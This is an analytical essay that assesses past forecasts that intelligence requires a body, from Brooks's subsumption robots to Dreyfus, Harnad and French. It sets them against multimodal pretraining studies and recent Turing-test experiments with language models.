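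In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict text, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction error, −log p. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. One model was trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. On text like that in the training set, adding video without captions gave a slightly better perplexity than text alone. Adding captioned images gave the worst result. On a less familiar collection of writing, every mixture did a little worse than text alone.

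Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions did the damage rather than the pictures, because captions differ in style from ordinary web text and the kinds that differed most did the most damage. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a much smaller study, supports this. Models trained on the text and captions from a multimodal training set, without the pictures, still scored lower on a grammar test than models trained on the original text. One of the lower-scoring models also had about nine per cent fewer training updates, which may explain part of the drop.

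*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, by researchers at Meta and Oxford, reports the most revealing experiment. The researchers trained small models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images, changing only the kind of image. Compared with training on text alone, natural photographs raised perplexity by 0.075 and video raised it by 0.052, while random visual noise lowered it by 0.183 and plain fields of a single colour lowered it by 0.211. Plain colour fields contain almost no information about the world, so experience of the world can't explain why they helped. The researchers think that an easy task in one medium helps the network with the other, while complex images compete with text for its limited capacity. The differences are small compared with the perplexities of about 16 in the paper's other small runs, and chance may account for some of them because the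 team used a single random starting point.

None of these studies found that pictures make a model much better at text. Tong and colleagues' result is more credible because they began by arguing that text leaves out the physics and geometry of the world, so they would presumably have welcomed a gain. A multimodal model's performance on text tasks therefore seems fairly good, though indirect, evidence of what text alone can achieve. It is not conclusive, because the models in these studies are far smaller than the leading ones, and the Meta and Oxford researchers think the relation could change in networks with more than a trillion parameters. Most of the tests also concern knowledge, mathematics, code or general prediction, and pictures could matter more for questions about how objects behave.

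### Experience inherited from human writers

A defender of embodiment can accept all this and still object that a text-only model is not a fair test, because people with bodies wrote its training text. When they wrote that ice is slippery or that a full bucket pulls on the arm, they described their sensorimotor experience, and the model uses that experience without having had any of its own.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) develop this objection in detail in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They separate three things that people mean by grounding: contact with the world through perception and movement, reliable causal channels from the world to a representation of it, and membership of a community whose members can ask one another for reasons. On their account, human writers have all three and a language model has none of its own. The model learns that people write "Paris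 is the capital of France" in certain contexts, and a human reader supplies the meaning. Floridi and colleagues conclude that such models bypass the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They don't think cameras would help, because an image file is another representation that people made, and they argue that even a robot only processes digital sensor data, whereas a person has experience.

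They also give the account a mathematical form. For a person in situation h, P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The model succeeds when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and any proposition in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable in a system without grounding. This sounds like a limit on what the system can do, but their definition concerns support and not truth. In one of their examples, a customer-service chatbot correctly answers a programming question, and they count this as a failure because the material assigned to it did not cover programming. A human clerk who remembered the answer from college would fail in the same way.

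Even if they are right about meaning, it doesn't follow that a machine needs a body of its own, as the forecast claimed. A machine that became generally competent by learning from others' experience would have done what Brooks ruled out.

The objection would also have applied to the symbolic programs, since people with bodies wrote the facts in Cyc and the description of the monkey and the bananas. Yet Brooks did not regard those programs as grounded through the experience of the people who wrote them. Trillions of words surely carry far more experience than hand-written facts do, but anyone who explains the success of language models this way has conceded that enough text can take the place of a body.

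A different claim is that no machine could become generally intelligent unless creatures with bodies had first left it a record of their experience. This is plausible, and the success of a language model trained on human writing can't count against it. Testing it would require a system that learned without any human record, in an environment made only of software. Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, given only the rules, but nobody has done the same for general abilities. The claim is still open, and it could be true even if the forecast that a machine would need its own body has failed.

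The objection is more useful as a source of new predictions. If text conveys only what people put into words, a model should be weak on things people rarely describe, such as how hard to grip an egg. That prediction tests the model's capability, not whether it understands what it says or means anything by "Paris". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to the objection in 2022, arguing that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states and that a language model could have such relations. Floridi and colleagues answer that in people those relations rest on experience and social practice.

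### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but that a system can be grounded without a body, which puts them between the two camps. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and they say grounding gives symbols consistent, causal values that depend on things outside the symbols. They extract four properties from five published definitions of intelligence: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think these four properties would satisfy all five definitions.

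They argue that prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone. Motivation needs grounding, because an agent has to rank states from better to worse and symbols alone provide no ranking. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes in an environment with consistent rules, but that environment can be software. Learning from experience requires a source of values, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, and a method of improvement, which training by trial and error already provides. They conclude that intelligence doesn't require a body, because none of these four properties does.

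The argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is sound if one accepts the definition. If the four properties are enough for intelligence and a software agent can have them all, a body can't be necessary. Their case that grounding is necessary is weaker. It requires showing that nothing could be intelligent without the properties that need grounding, and their main support is the argument that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. That is enough only if no ungrounded ability outside their list could satisfy one of them.

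Ma and Narayanan also accept that physical intuition may need a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. They add that a machine could in theory acquire it from images and other recordings, though very inefficiently, and that a body may be the only practical way. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich enough digital environment is so hard to build. Anyone who thinks handling objects is central to intelligence will feel that Ma and Narayanan have conceded the main point.

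In their thought experiment, a language model on a server has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs online, compares the returns and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers the money, completes identity checks and gets past websites that block automated visitors, but contributes no ideas. The person's work is mostly paperwork. The example is a reasonable picture of competence without a body, but it is not evidence that such an agent would succeed.

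Ma and Narayanan cite Harnad for the term "grounding", but they use it more widely than he did, and much more widely than Brooks. Their agent has no physical sensors or actuators, so Brooks would not consider it grounded. Harnad wanted grounding to work without a human interpreter, but Ma and Narayanan accept human ratings of a model's answers as a source of grounding, which relies on one. Their use of the term is closest to Harnad's when the symbols refer to software. An agent that can open, change and delete files has its own connection between the word "file" and actual files, but it has no such connection between the word "horse" and horses.

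The wider sense of grounding also makes Ma and Narayanan's main claim, that intelligence requires grounding, hard to test. They leave open whether text alone can ground meaning, and hold that their argument works either way, since the grounding could come from the text or from external labels. It is difficult to think of a capable machine that would then count as ungrounded, so the claim can't be scored in this form. It also can't be counted in favour of Brooks or Harnad, who used the word more narrowly. Ma and Narayanan do make a testable prediction when they write that a program which only manipulates symbols, without interaction, could not generalise beyond its training. A strong model trained purely to predict text could test that, but the two OpenAI models in the table can't, because they also learned by trial and error.

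## Brooks's forecast that intelligence must be built upward from simple robots

Brooks made his case mainly in two papers. He wrote "Intelligence without Representation" in 1987, but it wasn't published until 1991, and "Elephants Don't Play Chess" came out in between. Both argue that researchers should build complete but simple robots and add abilities step by step. We can compare four of their claims with what has happened since: that a system must be physically grounded to be intelligent, that mobility and perception must come first, that layered robots will scale up to human-level intelligence, and that explicit representation is the wrong unit for most of an intelligent system.

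### The case for starting with whole robots

In a 1987 paper, Brooks complained that nobody in AI talked about reproducing the whole of human intelligence any more. Researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems and hoped that the solutions would one day fit together. Brooks doubted this. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), a review of the paper's influence, quotes his view that human intelligence was "too complex and little understood" for anyone to divide it into the right pieces. If researchers divide it in the wrong places, good work on each piece may add up to very little. A simple robot avoids this problem because it is a complete system that has to sense and act by itself, and anyone can see whether it works.

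He also thought that programmers were doing the hard part themselves by deciding which facts matter. A programmer might tell a machine only that a person can sit or stand on a chair, which leaves the program little to do but search. Brooks concluded that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems".

The 1990 paper proposes that a robot consult the world itself instead of a stored description, under the slogan that the world is its own best model. A stored description of a room always leaves something out and goes out of date when someone moves a chair, while the room itself is current and complete. A robot that senses the right things often enough can therefore manage without much of a model. Brooks reported that once his group committed to physical grounding, the need for traditional symbols "soon fades entirely".

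### The argument from evolutionary time

Brooks appealed to the history of life to argue that sensing and moving should come first. His 1990 paper dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago and photosynthetic plants to a billion years later. It puts the first fish and other vertebrates at around 550 million years ago, insects at 450 million, reptiles at 370 million, mammals at 250 million, primates at 120 million, and humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million. It dates agriculture to 19,000 years ago, writing to less than 5,000 years ago, and what Brooks calls "expert" knowledge to the last few hundred years. Some of the paper's dates are wrong, but correcting them would hardly affect the argument. Farming is nearer 10,000 years old, and the paper puts dinosaurs at 330 million years ago, which is roughly 90 million years too early.

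Brooks concluded from these dates that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant moving and sensing well enough to survive, which he judged much harder because it took far longer to evolve.

The inference also assumes that the time evolution took over an ability measures its difficulty, and that engineers must face the same difficulties in the same order. Brooks's own dates are a problem for the first assumption. About 2.95 of the 3.5 billion years, or 84 per cent, had passed before the first fish. If time measures difficulty, most of the difficulty was in getting from single cells to simple animals, and a robot builder should start with the chemistry of the cell. Brooks sensibly didn't do this, so he needed another reason to start with movement.

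The late arrival of language is also ambiguous. Language may have come late because it needed foundations, and then evolved easily once they existed. But evolution would also have gone billions of years without language if it depended on a very unlikely combination of changes, and the delay would then partly reflect how hard language was to evolve.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) suggested instead that expertise developed quickly because people with language can store what they learn and teach it to their children. Cultural transmission is much faster than genetic transmission, so the short time between the first farms and modern expertise might not mean that the knowledge involved is simple. This seems a good explanation of the last 10,000 years, though it doesn't explain where language came from. It also gives some reason to expect that a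 machine that can learn from the written record could advance quickly without a body, although Kirsh did not draw that conclusion.

The second premise is also doubtful. Even if animals had to move before they could reason, engineers can start from materials that evolution never had, including everything people have written down. Brooks was more cautious in *Intelligence without reason*, another 1991 paper, where he wrote that studying what humans share with other animals "may well provide constraints" on higher-level thought. That is a reason to study insects, but it doesn't rule out other routes to intelligence.

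### How Allen worked

Brooks built behaviour-based robots in layers, using a design called the subsumption architecture. Each layer produces some behaviour by itself, and the designer adds new layers on top without changing the working ones below. Allen, the first robot his group built this way, had three layers. It carried a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes, and tracked its travel by odometry, measuring how far its wheels had turned.

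The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, and the force weakened with the square of the distance. In symbols, the total push was

F = −k Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the distance to the obstacle behind echo i, uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it, and k is a constant. If F was large enough, Allen moved in that direction. It would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurry away. A separate reflex stopped it whenever it was moving forward and something was right in front of it.

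The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading and added it, as another arrow, to the push from the obstacles. As an example with invented strengths, suppose the heading points straight at a wall with strength 1, and k is also 1. When the wall is two metres away, the push back is 0.25, so the robot still heads forward with a strength of 0.75. At one metre the heading and the push cancel, and at half a metre the push of 4 sends the robot backwards. The third layer used the sonar to find distant places and produced a heading towards one of them, which replaced the random heading.

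A higher layer takes control by suppression. It blocks a message travelling along a wire in the layer below and substitutes its own, which the motors receive as if it had come from the original source. In the 1990 version of the system, the block lasts for two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the group's machines. The higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer's messages get through again and the robot returns to its simpler behaviour.

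Allen's top layer suppressed only part of the control below it. It replaced the random heading with one towards a distant place, but the system still added the push from obstacles, and the stopping reflex worked as before. Allen could therefore swerve off course when someone stepped in its way. The top layer then used odometry to measure where the robot had gone and corrected the heading.

Allen had no map and no list of the objects in the room, yet it seemed to an observer to be trying to get somewhere. It still had representation in some sense, and Brooks himself called the repulsive forces its "internal representation", but it lacked a central description of the world in named symbols.

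### The evidence against starting with symbols

Supporters of the rival view, that researchers could start directly with symbols, can also appeal to evolution, since evolution sped up once there were symbols. Brooks's evidence against this view was that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse.

Brooks's robot did perform better than earlier ones. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalled that the few mobile robots of the time would sense, compute for fifteen minutes on a mainframe, move a couple of feet, and start again. They were also designed on the assumption that nothing else in the room would move. His robot, Allen, avoided people who walked up to it on its first day. He may have misremembered the hardware, because he said the system ran on a tiny onboard processor, whereas the 1990 paper says Allen depended on a separate computer. Still, the method needed very little computing, since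 two later robots, Tom and Jerry, each ran a three-layer program on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

This comparison is good evidence that a 1980s robot navigating an office should not have depended on a central symbolic model. It is weak evidence about anything else, because every robot in it had to move among obstacles, a task where sensing and reacting quickly matter most. Nobody had compared grounded and ungrounded machines on language or expert knowledge, and Brooks's robots could not have attempted either. Brooks admitted that the two sides had tackled human abilities in a different order, which made their successes hard to compare.

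Brooks's explanation, that ungrounded symbols will not match a robot's sensors and actuators, has the same limit, because a machine without sensors or actuators can't have this problem. To get from his evidence to the general hypothesis, he needed to show that language and reasoning depend on the same machinery as avoiding a wall, and his only support for that was the argument from evolution.

The robots being compared also differed in several ways. The symbolic robots tried to build detailed models, often from camera images, on slow computers. Allen used sonar and attempted much less. Faster computers might have narrowed the gap without any change to the symbolic approach.

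### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh accepted more of Brooks's position than his title suggests. He thought that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, and explained why with a jigsaw puzzle. A player who can't decide between five pieces can try one in the gap and learn from the result what to look for. A correct piece never spoils a later move, so the player doesn't need to plan ahead. Where the environment gives this much guidance, a creature can do well by looking in the right places at the right times.

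But Kirsh doubted that success with wandering and obstacle avoidance showed how to achieve higher abilities. He read Brooks as claiming that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to identify a feature that several objects share and consider whether other objects have it too. Someone with the concept of red can think about a red door while looking at a white one.

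He argued that much of ordinary life depends on this ability because what people need to know is often not in front of them. When someone makes tea for guests, reflexes are enough for the pouring and stirring, but not for working out how many cups and biscuits to put out. Arranging the plates on a tray means thinking about how many are still to come and whether the stack will survive the walk to the parlour. Using advice also depends on this ability. If you hear that a friend has broken his legs, you expect to see someone on crutches and can recognise him from a distance, although nothing you have seen has changed.

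Kirsh also thought that layered robots would generalise badly. Suppose a robot finds soda cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny round surface. It won't recognise a coffee cup, so its designer adds another layer for cups, and later one for fly swatters. A robot that could represent what cans and cups have in common would not need a new layer for each. Kirsh answered the complaint that reasoning is too slow for the real world by pointing out that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, which he thought must involve concepts of some kind.

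Brooks replied to critics, though apparently not to Kirsh by name. In a passage from *Intelligence without reason* that the 2020 historical review quotes, he wrote that the frequent criticism that he advocated no representation at all "is invalid". He said he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals, but that a robot could have partial models of the world. This reply doesn't meet Kirsh's objection. Kirsh had already noticed that the wires in these robots carry signals that vary with things in the world, and he wrote "concept-free" instead of "representation-free" because he thought concepts were the real issue.

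A robot called Toto is a better answer to Kirsh's argument that a creature retracing its steps needs a record of places that doesn't depend on the direction from which it first saw them. Brooks describes how Toto explored with twelve sonars and a compass and recognised walls, corridors and clutter. Whenever it met a new landmark, an unused behaviour module came to represent it and formed links with the modules for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button for a destination, activation spread through the links and guided the robot there. Toto therefore had a usable map without a central store of facts.

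However, Toto could use its map only to get around. It couldn't apply what it had learned about one corridor to a building it had never visited, or use a person's hint about a short cut. So most of Kirsh's objection still stands. The objection doesn't show that machines need hand-written symbols, which would also count against people who doubt that intelligence needs a body. Kirsh allowed that some architecture might combine ideas systematically without containing anything we could identify as a symbol. Language models, which turn tokens into long lists of learned numbers, look rather like the architecture he had in mind.

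### From simple robots to Cog

By 1990 Brooks's group had built several robots. Herbert collected soda cans, Genghis walked on six legs over rough ground, and Squirt, which weighed about 50 grams, hid in dark corners and came out towards where it had heard a noise. Brooks thought the results with another robot, Toto, suggested that his techniques would scale well.

The first unsolved problem Brooks listed was how to get more than about a dozen behaviour modules to cooperate. The robot Herbert already used fifteen just to find and pick up a can with its arm. Brooks also wanted a way to automate the design of new modules. Until someone found one, a designer had to work out each new ability by hand, much as Cyc's staff had to write millions of logical sentences.

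The most direct attempt to reach human intelligence from these beginnings was Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and his colleagues at MIT started building in 1993. They wanted to make a general-purpose, dexterous, autonomous robot and to learn about human cognition by building it. Other engineers had built robots with human-like joints, but the group said that nobody had tried to make a humanoid robot that was autonomous and intelligent. Cog was supposed to sense and move at human speed so that people could interact with it naturally. Its designers believed that abstract thought grows out of bodily experience, and that a machine would need a roughly human body to think in a roughly human way.

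Cog had a head with cameras, a torso and two arms, but no legs, which was surprising because Brooks had put moving around at the centre of intelligence. The project also went almost straight from insects to humans, though the 1990 paper's reasoning implies that a large share of the hard problems lay in the reptiles and mammals in between. Brooks may have had good practical reasons for the jump, since working through the animal kingdom in order would have taken longer than a career, but it meant that Cog was not a pure test of building upward in evolutionary order.

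Over the following years, the group got Cog to follow moving objects with its eyes and reach towards things it saw. It could also turn a crank and play with a Slinky by adjusting its arm movements to the forces it felt. Cog never came close to holding a conversation or acquiring expert knowledge. Work on it had ended by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

Brooks's approach lasted longer in simpler robots. He co-founded iRobot, and The New York Times describes him as perhaps best known for his work on the company's Roomba vacuum cleaner, which does a useful job with modest intelligence. Other engineers used behaviour-based methods for tasks such as keeping groups of robots in formation. The 2020 review also quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who expected in 1999 that inner models would become more evident as tasks became more "representation-hungry", meaning more concerned with distant,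 abstract or non-existent things. Clark's view fits the record well, since layered control worked when the robot's sensors could detect the relevant facts, and Cog did not extend it much beyond such tasks.

### Were language models ever the target?

One defense of Brooks is that he was attacking hand-written symbolic programs, whereas language models learn from data. The 1990 paper gives this some support. Its opening sections are about the symbol system hypothesis, and his complaint that researchers do the abstraction for their programs doesn't apply to a network that learns which features of a text matter. In a footnote, Brooks says the paper's subject is "completely unrelated to what is popularly known as Neural Networks".

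The footnote distinguishes Brooks's method from neural networks, but it does not say that neural networks could do without sensors and actuators. Neural networks were fashionable in 1990, and readers could easily have confused them with his networks of simple units. His hypothesis covers any intelligent system, with no exception for systems that learn. A text-only model has only typed input and output, which Brooks dismissed when he stated what an intelligent system needs: "Typed input and output are no longer of interest."

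Brooks did not use the defence himself when language models became famous. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, he applied his old objection to them in *What Will Transformers Transform?*. He wrote that they cannot reason, have no model of the world and have no way to connect their words to it. He compared a robot receiving instructions from such a model to a person listening to Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, with only the sounds to go on. He had doubts about whether symbol grounding was the right way to think about the problem, but said it was good enough for this argument. He also asked whether he was undervaluing language models out of cynicism, after so many waves of excitement about AI, and answered "Perhaps".

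In the same essay he suggested that the models might seem so clever because language has only "a tenuous connection to the world in which we live". This is plausible but doesn't fit easily with what he wrote in 1990. If language is only loosely connected to the world, a machine might learn to use it well without physical grounding, and language was one of the abilities supposed to depend on grounding. By May 2025, according to quotations in *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, he accepted that language models produce far better and more human-like language than any chatbot of the previous sixty years.

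Brooks's remark that the models cannot reason was about systems built before developers began training heavily on problems with checkable answers, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026. He has not given up the broader view. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent Brooks essay on Alan Turing and embodied intelligence, and says Brooks has spent much of his career advancing the idea that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world.

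The defence therefore covers only part of what Brooks said. His criticism of hand-written descriptions doesn't apply to language models, so their success isn't evidence against it. The defence doesn't cover the physical grounding hypothesis, because that was a claim about every intelligent system, and Brooks continued to treat it as one.

### Verdicts

These are the verdicts as of October 2026.

| Claim | Verdict |
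|---|---|
| A system must be physically grounded to be intelligent (literal reading) | Failed |
| A robot will do badly unless its knowledge is built up from its own sensing and acting (charitable reading) | Still open |
| Mobility and perception must come before language, expert knowledge and reason | Partly held |
| Layered robots will scale up to human-level intelligence | Failed |
| Explicit representation is the wrong unit for most of an intelligent system | Partly held |

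The literal grounding claim fails on the four abilities Brooks listed, because models with no physical sensors or actuators now converse, solve hard mathematical problems, write software and answer expert questions at a level that compares well with people. Many of the best models have learned from pictures, but Brooks required action as well as sensing. Someone who thinks intelligence includes much more than these four abilities could reasonably judge the claim less harshly. Whether the charitable reading holds depends on how well robots work when their controllers began as language models, which the demonstrations with Allen can't show.

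Mobility did not have to come before language and reasoning, as Brooks had claimed it must, since both arrived in machines that cannot move. He was right that moving and sensing are harder to engineer than they look, and robots still lag well behind language models. But this difficulty counts against his ordering, because it gave engineers good reason to try the easier abilities first. His further claim, that language becomes simple once a robot can cope with the physical world, remains untested because nobody has built such a robot and then added language to it from scratch.

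The verdict on scaling is the most debatable of the four. Brooks gave no date and admitted to relying on "vague hopes", and Cog had a tiny fraction of the money that companies have since spent on language models. With more resources, or with layers that learned instead of being designed by hand, the result might have been different. But Brooks said his side seemed to be claiming that it would eventually solve the whole problem. His own group worked towards that goal for about ten years, other researchers had the method for more than three decades, and none of them got from reflexes to language or reasoning. That seems enough to count against the method as he described it, although not against every way of building intelligence from robots.

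Brooks was right that writing down facts in named symbols would not produce most of the progress toward general intelligence. The systems that succeeded learned their own internal features, many of which engineers still find hard to interpret. But he was wrong about what would replace the symbols. His robots stored little because they could sense their surroundings again, whereas a language model has no surroundings to sense and has to rely on information stored in its learned parameters.

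## Forecasts that a machine without a body could not converse like a person

Brooks had no interest in typed conversation, but other writers accepted it as a test of intelligence and argued that a machine without a body would do badly at it. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. If interrogators consistently fail, the machine passes, and Turing thought we should then call it intelligent.

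Dreyfus expected computers to fail at recognising speech and at using language as people do. Harnad suspected that even a purely written test would require a robot's abilities. The cognitive scientist Robert French was sure that only something with a human body and a human life could pass it.

### Dreyfus on language as a bodily skill

Dreyfus published "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" in 1967 and expanded the argument in the chapter on the body in his 1972 book. The argument starts from his view that people recognise a whole before its parts. He thought a digital computer had to add up neutral details, and concluded that it could not recognise things as people do.

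Dreyfus took the next step of his argument from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone learning to drive, dance or pronounce a foreign language follows rules slowly at first, until the body takes over and the behaviour becomes flexible. Perception is a similar skill. To feel silk, a person has to move a hand in a certain way and expect certain sensations. The body can also transfer a skill from one organ to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance. Dreyfus suggested that language is "perhaps" such a skill too, which speakers acquire by "innately guided thrashing around" and use without following strict rules.

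The chapter's plainest forecast about language concerns mechanical secretaries, which some researchers had predicted would turn speech into typed words. Dreyfus replied that nobody knew how to begin making such a versatile device and that "further progress is unlikely". The machines of the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns. Beyond that, the regions that the programs assigned to different sounds became too small and crowded for the machines to separate reliably.

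Dreyfus was more careful about conversation. In a later essay, he allowed that computers might in principle speak our language, but doubted that "using current techniques, such communication will ever be achieved or even approached". In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he conceded that a list of AI's failures doesn't prove intelligent machines impossible. He wanted the optimists to show how a programmer could either ignore the human context or spell it out. Both passages are about computers that somebody has to program explicitly.

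The 1967 article's ping-pong argument, which Papert ridiculed, is about robots, not conversation. But another of Papert's objections applies to language. He complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as a sign that no method would work, and never considered the size of computers. Papert wrote that even if a task was beyond the machines of the 1960s, one could still ask about a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Much larger computers and methods that learn from recordings eventually solved dictation, and an ordinary phone now does it for almost any speaker. The phone's microphone is a sensor, but the phone doesn't explore or handle anything, and Dreyfus thought that passively receiving data was not enough.

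### Harnad's T2 and T3

*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) objects to Turing's test on the grounds that people can do much more than type, such as recognise, handle and describe real objects. Harnad proposed a harder test, in which the candidate must do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, so well that a person can't tell the difference. He later called the written test T2 and the harder, robotic one T3. He pointed out that a T2 machine couldn't even tell you the colour of a flower you enclosed with its birthday letter.

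That example concerns abilities that a written test leaves out, and nobody disputes it. But Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the written test without those abilities. He thought it "highly unlikely" that our linguistic abilities are independent of our robotic ones. He argued that many species can move and handle things without language, but that none he knew of has language without those abilities. He also found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" from hearsay alone. The argument from other species has the same weakness as Brooks's argument from evolution.

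In 1992 he put the point more cautiously, as a conjecture. He wrote that one reason no computer had yet passed the written test (TT) "may be that even successful TT capacity has to draw upon robotic capacity". He also set a demanding standard for passing, which required the machine to be indistinguishable from a human pen-pal to any judge, for a lifetime. He specifically excluded fooling some judges for five minutes.

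Harnad added in 1991 that the robotic abilities might be "latent", so the machine would need them without ever showing them in the test. He also thought that the machine's words needed "prior direct acquaintance" with objects. A text-only model has had none, even if engineers later build a robot controller out of it, as they now do with language models. It would therefore not fit his reasoning to defend the forecast by arguing that such models had latent robotic abilities all along.

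Harnad also argued that a machine could pass T2, the written test, and still not understand a word. He based this on Searle's Chinese room argument. Harnad held that T3 is immune to that argument, because sensing and moving are not just computation and Searle could not become the robot by following its program. This view of understanding is consistent with his claim that passing T2 probably requires a body, but only the claim about needing a body can be scored from a machine's performance.

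### French's subcognitive questions

French thought that Turing's test was already too hard and that Harnad was making it harder. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), which builds on a 1990 article, he compares Turing's test to a test of strength that consists of lifting a 5,000-pound rock. Anyone who passes is certainly strong, but nobody will ever pass. On his account, a machine could pass a rigorous written test only if it had lived as humans do, in a body essentially like ours.

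French's argument depends on questions he called subcognitive, which draw on the largely unconscious network of associations that people build up over a lifetime. One is how good the name Flugly would be for a glamorous Hollywood actress and for a child's teddy bear. Most people find it awful for the actress and fine for the bear. French thought this was because it sounds a little like "fluffy" and "cuddly", and because the "ugly" in it recalls the Ugly Duckling. Another is whether holding Coca-Cola in your mouth feels more like a slap on the backside, cold water on your head, cold soup in your mouth, or your foot waking up after going to sleep. Everyone he asked chose the foot, although none had thought about it before.

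The interrogator first asks a large random sample of the human candidate's population a long list of such questions and records the distribution of answers. During the test, she asks both candidates the same questions and judges the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's to be the human. French believed that, with enough questions, this method would always identify a computer that had not lived a human life.

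He had several reasons for thinking that a machine could not get the answers from stored words. The interrogator can make up endless questions of this kind, some with invented words, so nobody could program all the answers. People also don't decide by explicit rules that a programmer could copy. And the relevant facts are not in reference works. No dictionary, he wrote, mentions that piles of dry leaves are marvellous places for small children to hide. This is true, but stories and memoirs mention it fairly often, and he didn't consider a machine that had learned from those.

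French went further and claimed that typed questions can reveal a candidate's anatomy. If you press your palms together, fold the two middle fingers down so that their knuckles touch, and try to separate the tips of the other fingers one pair at a time, the ring fingers won't part. A person finds this out by trying, whereas a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of the muscles. But a machine can also know the result if someone has written it down, as French did, which weakens the example. Putting his published examples to a language model partly tests its memory, so a fair test would need new questions.

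French also didn't specify how to measure closeness, and the obvious method can rate a machine as more human than a person. Suppose the interrogator asks 100 questions, measures how many standard deviations each answer lies from the human average, and adds up the squares. An ordinary person will score about 100, because the squared distance averages about 1 per question. A machine that misses the average by half a standard deviation every time scores 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the interrogator would take the machine for the human. She could fix this by also checking whether a candidate's answers are suspiciously typical, but a machine that has learned what people usually say still has a much better chance of passing than French supposed.

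He argued against using his test to measure general intelligence because it would also reject intelligent people from other cultures or with unusual bodies. He did not conclude that intelligence needs a human body. If he is right, a generally intelligent machine without a body could still exist, but careful questioning would reveal that it was a machine.

### Turney's reply from word statistics

The computer scientist Peter Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a machine could find such answers in text. He took a sample of French's questions and sent queries to a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. The statistic behind his method compares how often two expressions appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

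log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of the text that contain each expression, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both close together. Suppose that "dry leaves" occurs on one page in 10,000 and "hiding place" on one in 20,000. By chance, both would appear together on one page in 200 million. If they actually appear together on one in 10 million, which is 20 times as often, the score is about 4.3. A pair that people rarely connect, such as banana splits and medicine, should score much lower. The program can therefore use what people have written about their experience of hiding, even though it has no such experience.

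Turney's reply undermines French's reason for thinking that text could not help, since his program needed neither a body nor answers typed in by a programmer. It doesn't show that a machine could get through French's whole procedure. Giving sensible answers to a sample of questions is much easier than matching a human profile across a long list, and counting whole words doesn't help with a name that nobody has ever written. Language models, however, break unfamiliar words into pieces, so they may connect "Flugly" with "ugly" and similar-sounding names, as French thought people do.

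### Turing tests of language models

For a long time there was little evidence to test these arguments against, because no program could hold a convincing conversation. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), members of the public chatted online with one partner at a time and judged whether it was human. The best version of GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7 per cent of its games, compared with 66 per cent for real people, 20 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The judges mostly relied on linguistic style (35 per cent of their reasons) and social and emotional traits (27 per cent).

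*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a design closer to Turing's. Each participant had five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran the experiment on two separate groups, undergraduates at UC San Diego and people recruited online. The groups played 1,023 games in total, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human*. In some games, the researchers used a "persona" prompt to instruct the model to adopt a particular human character and writing style.

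| System | Persona prompt | Games in which participants chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Participants had to choose which of two partners was the person, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent. LLaMa's 56 per cent was statistically indistinguishable from that. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so participants picked the real person in only 27 per cent of games. Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from a person, because participants noticed some difference but mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

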